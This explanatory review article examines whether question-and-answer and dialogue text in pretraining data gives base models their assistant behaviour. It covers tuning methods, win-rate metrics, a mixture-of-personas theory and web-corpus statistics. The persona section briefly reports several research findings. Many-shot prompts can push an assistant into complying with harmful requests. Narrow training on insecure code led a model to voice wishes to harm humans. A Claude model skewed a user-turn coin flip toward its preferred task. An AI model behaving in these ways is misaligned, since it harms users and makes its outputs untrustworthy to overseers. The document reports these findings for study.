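# Question-and-answer text in pretraining data as a source of assistant behaviour in language models

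## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a large collection of documents, most of them from the web. A second, usually much shorter round of training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests.

The second round of training can work even when it is very small. One possible explanation is that the model has already learned the pattern of request and reply, which is common in forum threads, FAQ pages, interviews, plays and quoted conversation. The second round would then only select that pattern from the many others the model could follow.

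That explanation raises two separate questions, which are how much assistant behaviour the model has before anyone tunes it and whether question-and-answer text put it there. Researchers have far more evidence on the first question than on the second, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

### One prompt, two continuations

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A model that has only learned to continue text may follow it with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction, because on a web page the line could be part of a list of requests, where the most likely next line is another request. A tuned model starts with something like "Tiramisu is made by", explains the method, and stops.

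An untuned model can also give the right answer and then keep writing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without assistant training, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output correctly begins with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and some calendar facts about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on a Llama base, also names Bush, but its whole answer is two sentences giving his name and dates in office.

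OpenAI met the same problem with its customers. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research there, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of a random web page. Fortune (2022) reported that the same request might produce more phrases like the request itself, as in the tiramisu example.

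### From text predictor to assistant

*Pretraining* is the first stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ is then a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. This objective does not distinguish questions from answers, or good answers from bad ones. The text used is the *pretraining corpus*, and the result is a *base model*, which has been pretrained but not yet tuned towards assistant behaviour. That boundary has become less clear because developers now often end pretraining with *mid-training*, a late stage on selected data that may include instructions and answers. Some models released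 as "base" have therefore already been trained on examples of assistant behaviour.

*Instruction tuning* continues training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model still predicts tokens, but the loss counts only those in the response. Training minimises −log p(response | instruction), averaged over the pairs. *Response tuning* is a variant that removes the instructions and trains only on the good responses.

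*Preference training* uses judgements of answers in place of example answers. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts trained the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. The contractors preferred the largest resulting model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 prompted with worked examples in 71%. Developers have since added reinforcement learning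 on tasks with a checkable result, such as maths problems.

A *chat template* is a fixed set of markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. The model still continues a document, but the document is now a transcript with the reply missing. The wording of the markers seems to matter little, since Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions still held when they replaced the labels for user and assistant with bare letters. The speaker in the assistant's turn is a *persona*, a character or type of speaker that the model can imitate because such speakers occur in its training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases its account of assistants on that idea.

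### Four claims in one

Some definitions first. *Dialogue-like text* is text in which one party speaks or asks and another replies. *Assistant-style behaviour* means replying to a request with a relevant, helpful and complete answer, then stopping. A behaviour is *latent* if a model can produce it under some prompt or after some small change but does not show it by default, and *elicitation* is bringing out a latent behaviour, as opposed to teaching a new one. With these terms the explanation comes apart into four claims:

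1. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of dialogue-like text (the corpus claim).
2. Base models already hold a mapping from requests to good answers (the mapping claim).
3. Tuning selects this mapping and does not build it (the selection claim).
4. Question-and-answer formats in particular, and not text in general, put the mapping there (the format claim).

Each of these claims can be false while others are true. A corpus full of conversation may not teach helpfulness, because much conversation is unhelpful. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected forum answers as tuning data for *LIMA*, they could filter Stack Exchange automatically but had to pick Reddit posts by hand, because the most upvoted Reddit answers tend to be jokes or trolling. The mapping claim could be right and the selection claim wrong if a base model can tell a good answer from a bad one but tuning also adds abilities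 the model lacked.

The format claim is the easiest to take for granted. If a base model does connect requests with good answers, it may have learned this from forums, or from any text in which a heading names something and the body provides it, such as a cookbook page headed "Tiramisu". For the *LIMA* tuning data, Zhou and colleagues took 200 wikiHow articles and used each title ("How to cook an omelette?") as the prompt and the article as the response. These articles are a borderline case because they aren't written as conversations but can be turned into exchanges between user and assistant with hardly any editing.

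Most published evidence bears on the mapping and selection claims, probably largely because they are cheaper to test. Researchers can download a base model and prompt it or tune it lightly. Testing the format claim properly requires changing the pretraining text and training a model again from the start.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that support for the selection claim had come mainly from informal observation and from the indirect inference that, because light methods suffice to produce an assistant, the change must be light. Even if that inference holds, it doesn't show which pretraining documents the assistant behaviour came from.

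### From GPT-2 to the superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that language models can learn tasks from raw text is older than today's chatbots. In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about 8 million web documents and argued that such text contains "naturally occurring demonstrations" of tasks. Their examples are ordinary sentences in which a writer quotes some French and then gives the English, and a model has to learn some translation to predict them.

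"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" used cues common on the web to prompt GPT-2 to do these tasks. Given a passage, a conversation about it and the characters "A:", GPT-2 scored 55 on a reading test where people score 89. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on the test's 127,000 examples. The cue for summaries was "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), added after the article. GPT-2's summaries averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries with the cue and 15.0 without it, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The cue changed what GPT-2 did, but its summaries were still poor, which shows the difference between eliciting a task and being able to do it well.

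"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, does not make the format claim, though. It describes earlier work on learning from dialogue as attractive but expresses concern that the approach is "overly restrictive". It favours varied text of every kind instead.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, scaled the approach up to GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They specified each task in the prompt, with an instruction alone or with up to about a hundred worked examples, and changed no weights. On a trivia test, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

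Sanh, Webson and colleagues made the format claim explicitly a year later, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They suggest that a model might learn the format and structure of question answering from a web forum. They add that many sites simply list trivia questions with answers, which is in effect training data for answering questions from memory, and they hypothesise that such material "plays a large role" in what base models can do. In their experiment, they deliberately tuned a model on many tasks written as prompts, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of kinds it had not trained on, at about a sixteenth of the size. The experiment did not test whether web text had already had a similar effect during pretraining.

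Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced the name "instruction tuning" for much the same procedure, which they applied to a 137-billion-parameter model using more than 60 datasets. They suggest that base models are weak because a bare instruction does not look like the text they trained on. Consistent with this, tuning helped on only three of seven tasks that were already phrased as sentences to finish. But dialogue in the pretraining corpus was evidently not enough to make answering the default. Their base model had trained on dialogue as well as web pages and Wikipedia, and they still judged it unsuitable for plain instructions until it was tuned.

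The terms of the selection claim were in use by January 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* said that InstructGPT training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. Its argument was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so could teach the model little that was new.

In May 2023, Zhou and colleagues tuned a base model on 1,000 examples and proposed the best-known version of the claim, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the tuning stage, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

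This combines the mapping claim and the selection claim. It assumes that suitable formats exist somewhere in the pretraining distribution, but does not say which documents supply them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, so critics can read the hypothesis as predicting that performance on any task will level off after very little tuning, and then refute that prediction. Lambert accepts elicitation as a fair description of light tuning, but thinks the hypothesis is wrong about the heavy reinforcement learning behind current frontier models.

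### What a win rate measures

Many of the experiments on these claims report a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The usual instrument is AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It has a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The model under test, m, and a baseline model, b, each answer every instruction x. The judge, itself a language model (a version of GPT-4), compares the two answers z and returns a probability f that m's is better. The win rate is the average:

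win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

A model compared with itself scores 50%, so a score of 50% means the judge rates the two models as equal in quality. Swapping the two models changes a score of w to 100 − w.

The judge tends to score longer answers higher. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, which scores 50.0% by construction, to be concise, its score fell to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, its score rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average, which estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. After this correction, the scores for the concise and detailed versions range only from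 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length-controlled score still varies with length: in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. The judge also favours lists and its own output. A gap of three or four points between two models therefore means little, though a gap of forty is still meaningful.

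The win rate also depends on the opponent. The public leaderboard used GPT-4 Turbo, while Hewitt and colleagues compared each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base, so scores from the two set-ups are not comparable. In their set-up, the untuned Llama-2-7B wins 2.4% of the time. A model that answered every prompt acceptably, but always a little worse than its opponent, could score close to zero with a confident judge, so this figure does not mean that the model follows only 2.4% of instructions. As a rule of thumb, they find that typical base-model output scores in the low single digits and that models with reasonable responses score above 10%.

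Length control is particularly awkward for base models because it deliberately discounts length, and stopping in the right place is part of assistant-style behaviour. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the estimate is reliable only if each model gives some long and some short answers. A base model may not meet this condition, because it may always ramble.

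The instructions are mostly simple English requests like those people type into a chatbot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) notes that *LIMA* and the work that followed it relied mainly on chat-style tests like these, where a mostly cosmetic change to the response improves results considerably. A high win rate after light tuning is good evidence that a model now answers like an assistant, but poor evidence about whether tuning can improve its mathematics.

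## Why a small push could be enough: the theory

The 1,000 fine-tuning examples in *LIMA* contain very little text compared with a pretraining corpus. Simple probability shows how they could still change a model's behaviour so much, if we treat the base model as a mixture of many narrower predictors, one for each kind of document or speaker in its corpus. Prompting and tuning then change the weight of each predictor.

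### The mixture

Let x be the prompt and y a possible continuation. The mixture is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here c is a kind of document or speaker, such as a cookbook page, a list of requests, a forum thread with an expert reply, or a thread where someone replies with a joke. p(y | x, c) is the probability of the continuation y after the prompt x if the text is of kind c. p(c | x) is the weight of c, the probability that the text is of kind c given the prompt. By Bayes' rule this weight is proportional to p(c) · p(x | c), so a kind of text gets a high weight if it is common and often contains prompts like x.

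In the tiramisu example, the list of requests gets much of the weight. The model may still be able to give a good recipe under another c, but that c has too little weight for the recipe to appear often.

A developer can raise the weight on the wanted c in two ways. A longer prompt adds text that fits c, which changes p(c | x) for that prompt only. Tuning changes p(c), and so affects every prompt. In the ideal case, which the selection claim describes, p(y | x, c) stays the same, and the tuned model's recipe is exactly as good as the one the base model would have written in the right context. The mapping claim is that p(y | x, c) gives good answers for at least one c. The formula leaves the format claim open, because it does not specify which documents a useful c came from.

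Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy encyclopedia that really is a mixture of three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no label. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five statements. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned the separate author types as well as the mixture, and a change to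 its internal state could select one of them.

Real models don't separate their authors so cleanly, but prompts can have a similar effect. Andreas discusses a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the test questions, so the 20-point gain must have come from knowledge the model already had. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, and reweighting alone may not be able to correct those.

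The mixture describes outputs, and a network need not contain a separate part for each c. *R²A* (2026) similarly splits a model's behaviour into "persona selection" and "persona realization", and makes the same point about its own formula.

### How many examples it takes

Suppose there are only two components. One is an answer by a knowledgeable helper, with a weight of 2%, and the other is everything else. Suppose also that each training example is three times likelier under the helper than under the alternatives. Each example then multiplies the helper's odds by three:

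odds after n examples = (0.02 / 0.98) · 3ⁿ

The odds start at 1 to 49. Eight examples multiply the odds by 3⁸ = 6,561, which brings them to about 134 to 1, or a weight of 99.3%. The table shows the same calculation for two much less favourable starting points.

| Examples | Helper starts at 2% | Helper starts at one in a trillion | Helper starts at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 1 in a trillion | 0 |
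| 4 | 62% | 8 in 100 billion | 0 |
| 8 | 99.3% | 7 in a billion | 0 |
| 26 | over 99.9% | 72% | 0 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0 |

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the helper's rarity, so if the helper were a thousand times rarer, six or seven more examples would make up for it. But if the helper were absent altogether, its probability would be zero, and no number of examples could raise it.

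It matters more how distinctive the examples are. If each were only 1.1 times more likely under the helper, it would take 93 examples to have the same effect as those eight. Tuning data that a joker or a spammer would have been just as likely to write would barely change the weights.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved a version of this result for prompts. In their model of a corpus, each document has a hidden *concept* that governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for instance, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and end with "Marie Curie was". The next word should be "Polish", but no ordinary biography goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept.

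The proof compares each rival concept θ with the right one, θ*. After n examples, the evidence has multiplied the rival's weight relative to θ* by exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

In the worked example above, rₙ is −log 3. In general, it tends to a negative number as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The rival's factor then shrinks towards zero, and the model's top prediction becomes correct.

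The proof assumes that the right concept is among those in the corpus. Xie and colleagues tested this assumption by training small transformers on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but the models failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the corpus. They also failed after training on a corpus of random transitions, even though it included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

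This is direct evidence that prompting can't make up for a component the network lacks, though only in a toy setting. Tuning, unlike prompting, changes the network's parameters, so it might build the missing component.

### Where the arithmetic idealises

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give the conditions under which a trained network is exactly a mixture of this kind. The training sequences must come from a process that first picks a hidden task and then generates text from it, and training needs unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation. Otherwise, the mixture is an approximation.

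For prompts, the approximation can be very good. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters up to 128 examples of how a certain character, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They modelled the log-odds after N examples as

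log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount that makes later examples count for less. (A further term covers direct changes to the network's internal activity.) The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on held-out data. As in the table, the probability stays low for a while, then rises steeply and levels off.

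The discount raises the number of examples needed, especially for rare helpers. With γ = log 3 and an illustrative α = 0.5, a helper that starts at 2% passes even odds after 13 examples instead of 4, and one that starts at one in a trillion needs 633 instead of 26. That is still fewer than the number of examples in *LIMA*, but the margin is much smaller than in the simple version.

Bigelow and colleagues worked with a model that was already an assistant. They fitted the formula's constants to averages of the model's behaviour and did not tune the model itself. Their result therefore supports the mixture as a description of prompting, but applying it to tuning requires a further assumption.

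Gradient descent, the procedure behind tuning, differs from Bayesian updating. An exact Bayesian update changes only the weights of the components, and seeing the same example twice adds no evidence. A gradient step changes parameters that many components share, so it can alter p(y | x, c) as well as p(c), and a second pass over the same example moves the model again. The developer also chooses the step size. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post about the persona selection model argues that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning, but usually with settings that make each new document count for more than a pretraining document did. If so, the arithmetic overestimates how many examples tuning needs, whereas the discount for later examples suggests that it underestimates the number. The qualitative conclusion about rarity and absence is more reliable than any particular number of examples.

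Some evidence suggests that tuning changes p(y | x, c) somewhat, as well as selecting among personas. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how strongly different personas change a model's answers before and after tuning. The effects mostly keep their direction, but their size changes unevenly. In the OLMo-3 model, instruction tuning strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the contrasts between genders shrank in all three tasks. If tuning only made one persona more likely by default, explicitly asking for another should have had much the same effect as before.

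### From kinds of text to characters

Most discussions of chatbots put the same idea in terms of characters. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its output as *simulacra*. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied that description to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by putting a short script before the user's words. The script introduces the speakers and gives some sample dialogue, with each speaker's name followed by a colon, as in a play. The most likely continuation is then whatever a character like the one in the script would say next.

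The model does not have to settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, whereas a chatbot only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits the answers. In terms of the mixture, each answer narrows p(c | x), but several values of c can remain possible at the end.

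Shanahan and colleagues list novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles as sources of the characters. They say models play a knowledgeable assistant well because the training set has plenty of examples of such behaviour. This is close to the format claim, but they give no counts or experiments, and only some of the sources they list are dialogue.

The *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to tuning. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this persona. More formally, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and each training pair (x, y) raises the weight of those that would answer x with y. The result is still a distribution,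 so a prompt can shift it further. That would explain why a prompt with many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can make it comply with the next one.

Much of the evidence is about how narrow training generalises. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it produced statements about wanting to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. These results are easier to explain if each example raises the weight of every character who might have produced it, along with that character's other traits, than if training teaches only the behaviour in the examples. The insecure-code result also disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing it on request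 is not a sign of malice.

The behaviour of finished assistants provides further evidence. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why anyone would train an assistant to write as if it were human, but human speakers in the corpus write this way all the time.

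Some measurements inside networks suggest that models represent character traits before tuning. *Persona vectors* are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to such traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that vectors extracted early in pretraining still change the expected trait in the fully tuned model. Lu and colleagues' "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with assistant-like characters, also exists before tuning.

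One critic replied to Marks and colleagues that most of this evidence could have supported the theory whichever way it came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the tuned model had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that it had selected a careless programmer. A co-author answered that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason and look egregious, and that the bird names are even harder to explain away. The critic conceded the point about the bird names but still asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

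In the mixture, a high base rate of careless programmers matters a great deal after one example and very little after many. If a malicious author is three times as likely as a careless one to write each example, seven examples outweigh a thousandfold difference in base rates. The two sides disagree about this ratio, and neither has measured it. Until someone estimates such quantities independently, the persona selection model will be better at explaining results than at predicting them.

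Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They accept that training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, which no persona in the pretraining corpus could have known. They cite mixed evidence on how common such learning is. One study found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes unlike those in their pretraining data, while another found that small models tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to learn to solve them from scratch.

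Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that a pure selection account does not explain well. The prompt describes a user flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model then has to continue the *user's* turn, announcing the result. In one case it gave "heads", which led to the preferred task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the base model gave the two results around even odds. A model that only predicted what each speaker would say should not favour the result that leads to its preferred task. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other speakers, but they consider the strict view, on which tuning merely conditions the base model's predictions, somewhat too strong. They expect that "post-training as elicitation" may become less accurate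 as developers scale up training after the pretraining stage.

The persona selection model does not depend on question-and-answer text. A language model could learn what a patient, knowledgeable person is like from textbooks, speeches or a novel's narrator. Evidence that tuning selects a persona therefore supports the mapping and selection claims but is only weakly relevant to the format claim.

### Three rival accounts

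At least three accounts can explain why light tuning produces an assistant:

- **Selection of an existing format.** Dialogue in the corpus taught the model to follow a request with an answer, and tuning raises the weight of that pattern.
- **Recombination.** The model has general abilities that do not come from dialogue, such as staying on a topic, following a heading with matching text and explaining a procedure. Tuning combines them into a pattern of request and reply that the corpus need not contain.
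- **Construction.** The base model has knowledge and grammar but no useful link between requests and answers, and tuning builds one.

The idea that a small push cannot work if the concept c is absent from the corpus treats c as a single unit. The most serious challenge to this idea is that a model might assemble c from parts it has learned separately. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might divide into semantics (what the text is about) and syntax (how it is arranged). A model that has learned general operations such as copying and reordering could then handle combinations it has never seen. Perhaps an assistant needs little more than what cookbooks and other texts with headings provide.

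Construction is possible in principle, since networks that start from random parameters have reached superhuman play at chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without any human games. It is a much less plausible explanation of the results in *LIMA*, because 1,000 examples would have to build the link between requests and answers even for topics they never mention.

The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for a model pretrained on the same facts as an ordinary model but without any dialogue. The table compares the two models.

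| Account | Before tuning, with a good prompt | After light tuning | After heavy tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Answers far less often than the ordinary model | Much worse than the ordinary model | Catches up only if tuning builds the missing format |
| Recombination | Answers somewhat less readily | About as good | About as good |
| Construction | No difference, since neither model answers well | No difference, since both need more data | No difference, since both answer well |

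A large gap after light tuning would favour selection, but a small gap would be harder to interpret because recombination and construction both predict it. Telling those two apart requires testing whether ordinary models can already answer well with a good prompt or very little tuning.

A small gap might not be evidence against selection if the filter missed some dialogue. In the simple version of the arithmetic, removing 99.9% of the dialogue makes the format a thousand times rarer, but the model needs only six or seven extra examples to make up for it. Filtering is also difficult because forums and interviews contain facts and informal language that are rare elsewhere. If a researcher deletes them without putting the same information back in another form, the assistant might be worse only because its training data contained less information.

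The accounts may also be right about different parts of assistant behaviour. By Marks and colleagues' own description, the syntax for calling tools is an example of construction. An assistant's use of a human phrase such as "our ancestors" looks like selection, and following a request with text on the same subject could come from recombination. An experiment that reports a single win rate would average over all of these behaviours.

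## How much question-and-answer text and dialogue the corpora contain

If tuning selects a format that the base model learned in pretraining, the pretraining corpus must contain that format. In one cleaned web corpus, about 1% of the text is on pages in an explicit question-and-answer format, and about 12% is on pages that mainly record people talking or replying to each other. Both figures come from an automatic classifier and exclude dialogue on other kinds of pages.

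### Sorting web pages by format

The figures come from WebOrganizer, a system for sorting web pages by topic and format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 200 billion tokens after removing junk and duplicates. They defined 24 formats and had a large model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, choose one for each page in a sample. Labelling every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce the large model's choices, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

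The table shows the formats most likely to contain dialogue. The last two columns show how the shares change when a developer keeps only the pages that score highest on one of two common quality filters.

| Format | What it covers | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment Section | Discussion forums, comments under articles | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
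| Audio Transcript | Interviews, hearings, films, podcasts, lectures | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Q&A Forum | Sites such as Stack Exchange and Quora | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| FAQ | Lists of frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Total of the above | | 12.0% | 7.8% | 21.0% |
| Creative Writing | Stories, chapters of novels, poems, lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Q&A forums and FAQs together account for 1.2% of the corpus, or about 2.4 billion tokens. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9%, followed by product pages at 11.5%. The 12% total slightly overstates the share of question-and-answer text and dialogue, because it includes lectures and speeches, which have only one speaker.

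The choice of filter strongly affects how much Q&A text and dialogue a corpus contains. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, which halves the share of comment sections. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, which more than triples the share of Q&A forums. Developers who use it therefore select web pages partly for their resemblance to an assistant's answers.

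The classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of pages overall, and on 80.5% in its worst format. Wettig and colleagues measured this only on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which excluded about a fifth of pages. The large model is also an imperfect standard, because it gave the same answer only 97% of the time when they shuffled the order of the options. Errors of this size hardly affect the figure for blogs but could seriously distort the small categories. If the classifier wrongly put one in 200 of the other pages under Q&A Forum, those pages would make up more than half of that category's 0.8%.

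*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to label a large, lightly cleaned collection of English web text by *register*, the linguist's term for a kind of text that goes with a particular situation. It found 314 billion tokens of "Interactive Discussion" and 32 billion of "Spoken", which covers interviews and speeches. These are about 11% and 1% of the total across its nine main registers. The percentages are rough because a page can have several registers or none. WebOrganizer's two forum categories add up to 9.1%, which is close to the "Interactive Discussion" share despite the different definitions, classifiers and crawls.

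Discussion is not the most common kind of web text in other languages either. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) sorted web text in 104 languages by type and found that narrative, especially news reports, is usually the most common. In the larger European languages, persuasive text, notably descriptions of things for sale, is as common as narrative or more so.

WebOrganizer's count also has the advantage of including little chatbot-written text, because its pages come from crawls that end in late 2022 (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025, *Essential-Web v1.0*). More recent corpora can contain chatbot transcripts and added instruction data.

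### Extracting the pairs themselves

A format label applies to a whole page and doesn't show whether the page contains a usable question-and-answer pair. Many websites, however, mark individual questions and answers in their HTML with a shared vocabulary called schema.org, often to help search engines. In *CCQA*, Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) collected all questions and answers with these tags from 13 Common Crawl snapshots made between May 2020 and May 2021. They found about 130 million pairs, of which 55 million were unique. About 60 million of the pairs were in English, and 24 million of those were unique.

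Human readers checked the quality of 400 pairs. They understood 96.5% of the questions but judged that only 86% had enough context for anyone to answer them. The question and answer made sense together in 82% of the pairs, though the readers did not check whether the answers were true. Answers averaged 57 words. Stack Exchange supplied the most pages, just under 8% of the total, and the hotel and travel sites Hotels, ViaMichelin and Vrbo were also among the top five sources.

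At about 100 words a pair, the unique English pairs contain some 2.4 billion words. The web probably contains far more question-and-answer text, because the method misses every site that does not use the tags. Even so, people have already written tens of millions of question-and-answer pairs, compared with the 1,000 examples in *LIMA*.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, wanted pairs good enough to tune a model on, mainly in mathematics and science. They worked in three steps:

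1. Recall. They collected 100,000 exam problems from educational sites and trained a simple classifier to tell these from random web pages. They used it to retrieve 100 billion tokens of similar text, had GPT-3.5 pick out the promising websites, and retrained the classifier on pages from those sites. After a second retrieval and another check of the websites, this time by GPT-4, they had 18 million documents.
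2. Extraction. They stripped out advertisements and page code, then prompted an open language model to copy out any question with its answer. The model could also return nothing. Only 30% of the documents contained a natural pair, which left roughly 5 million candidates.
3. Refinement. Two language models rewrote the candidates, removing unrelated material, tidying the format and supplying missing explanations. The final dataset has 10 million pairs.

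The figure of 10 million overstates what was on the web, because the number of pairs doubled during refinement and models wrote part of the text. People compared 50 refined pairs with the originals and found that 78% had improved and 10% now contained invented material.

The low yield shows that text like an assistant's best answers is much rarer in the corpora than text with a question in it. Even among documents selected twice for their resemblance to exam problems, most did not contain a question with its answer, and many of the answers gave a result without explanation. Training on the raw documents helped only a little.

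### The named sources in older corpora

Dialogue is easier to find in older corpora because developers often built them from named collections before relying so heavily on web crawls. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) documented the 22 collections in *The Pile*, an 825 GiB corpus used to train several open models. The shares below account for a model seeing some collections more than once.

| Source | Content | Size | Share of training text |
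| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | Users' questions and answers | 32.2 GiB | 5.13% |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 13.0 GiB | 1.55% |
| Ubuntu IRC | Chat logs about a computer operating system | 5.5 GiB | 0.88% |
| EuroParl | Proceedings of the European Parliament | 4.6 GiB | 0.73% |
| Hacker News | Comment threads, mostly on technology and business | 3.9 GiB | 0.62% |
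| YouTube Subtitles | Captions written by people | 3.7 GiB | 0.60% |
| Three book collections | Fiction and non-fiction | 118.1 GiB | 14.99% |

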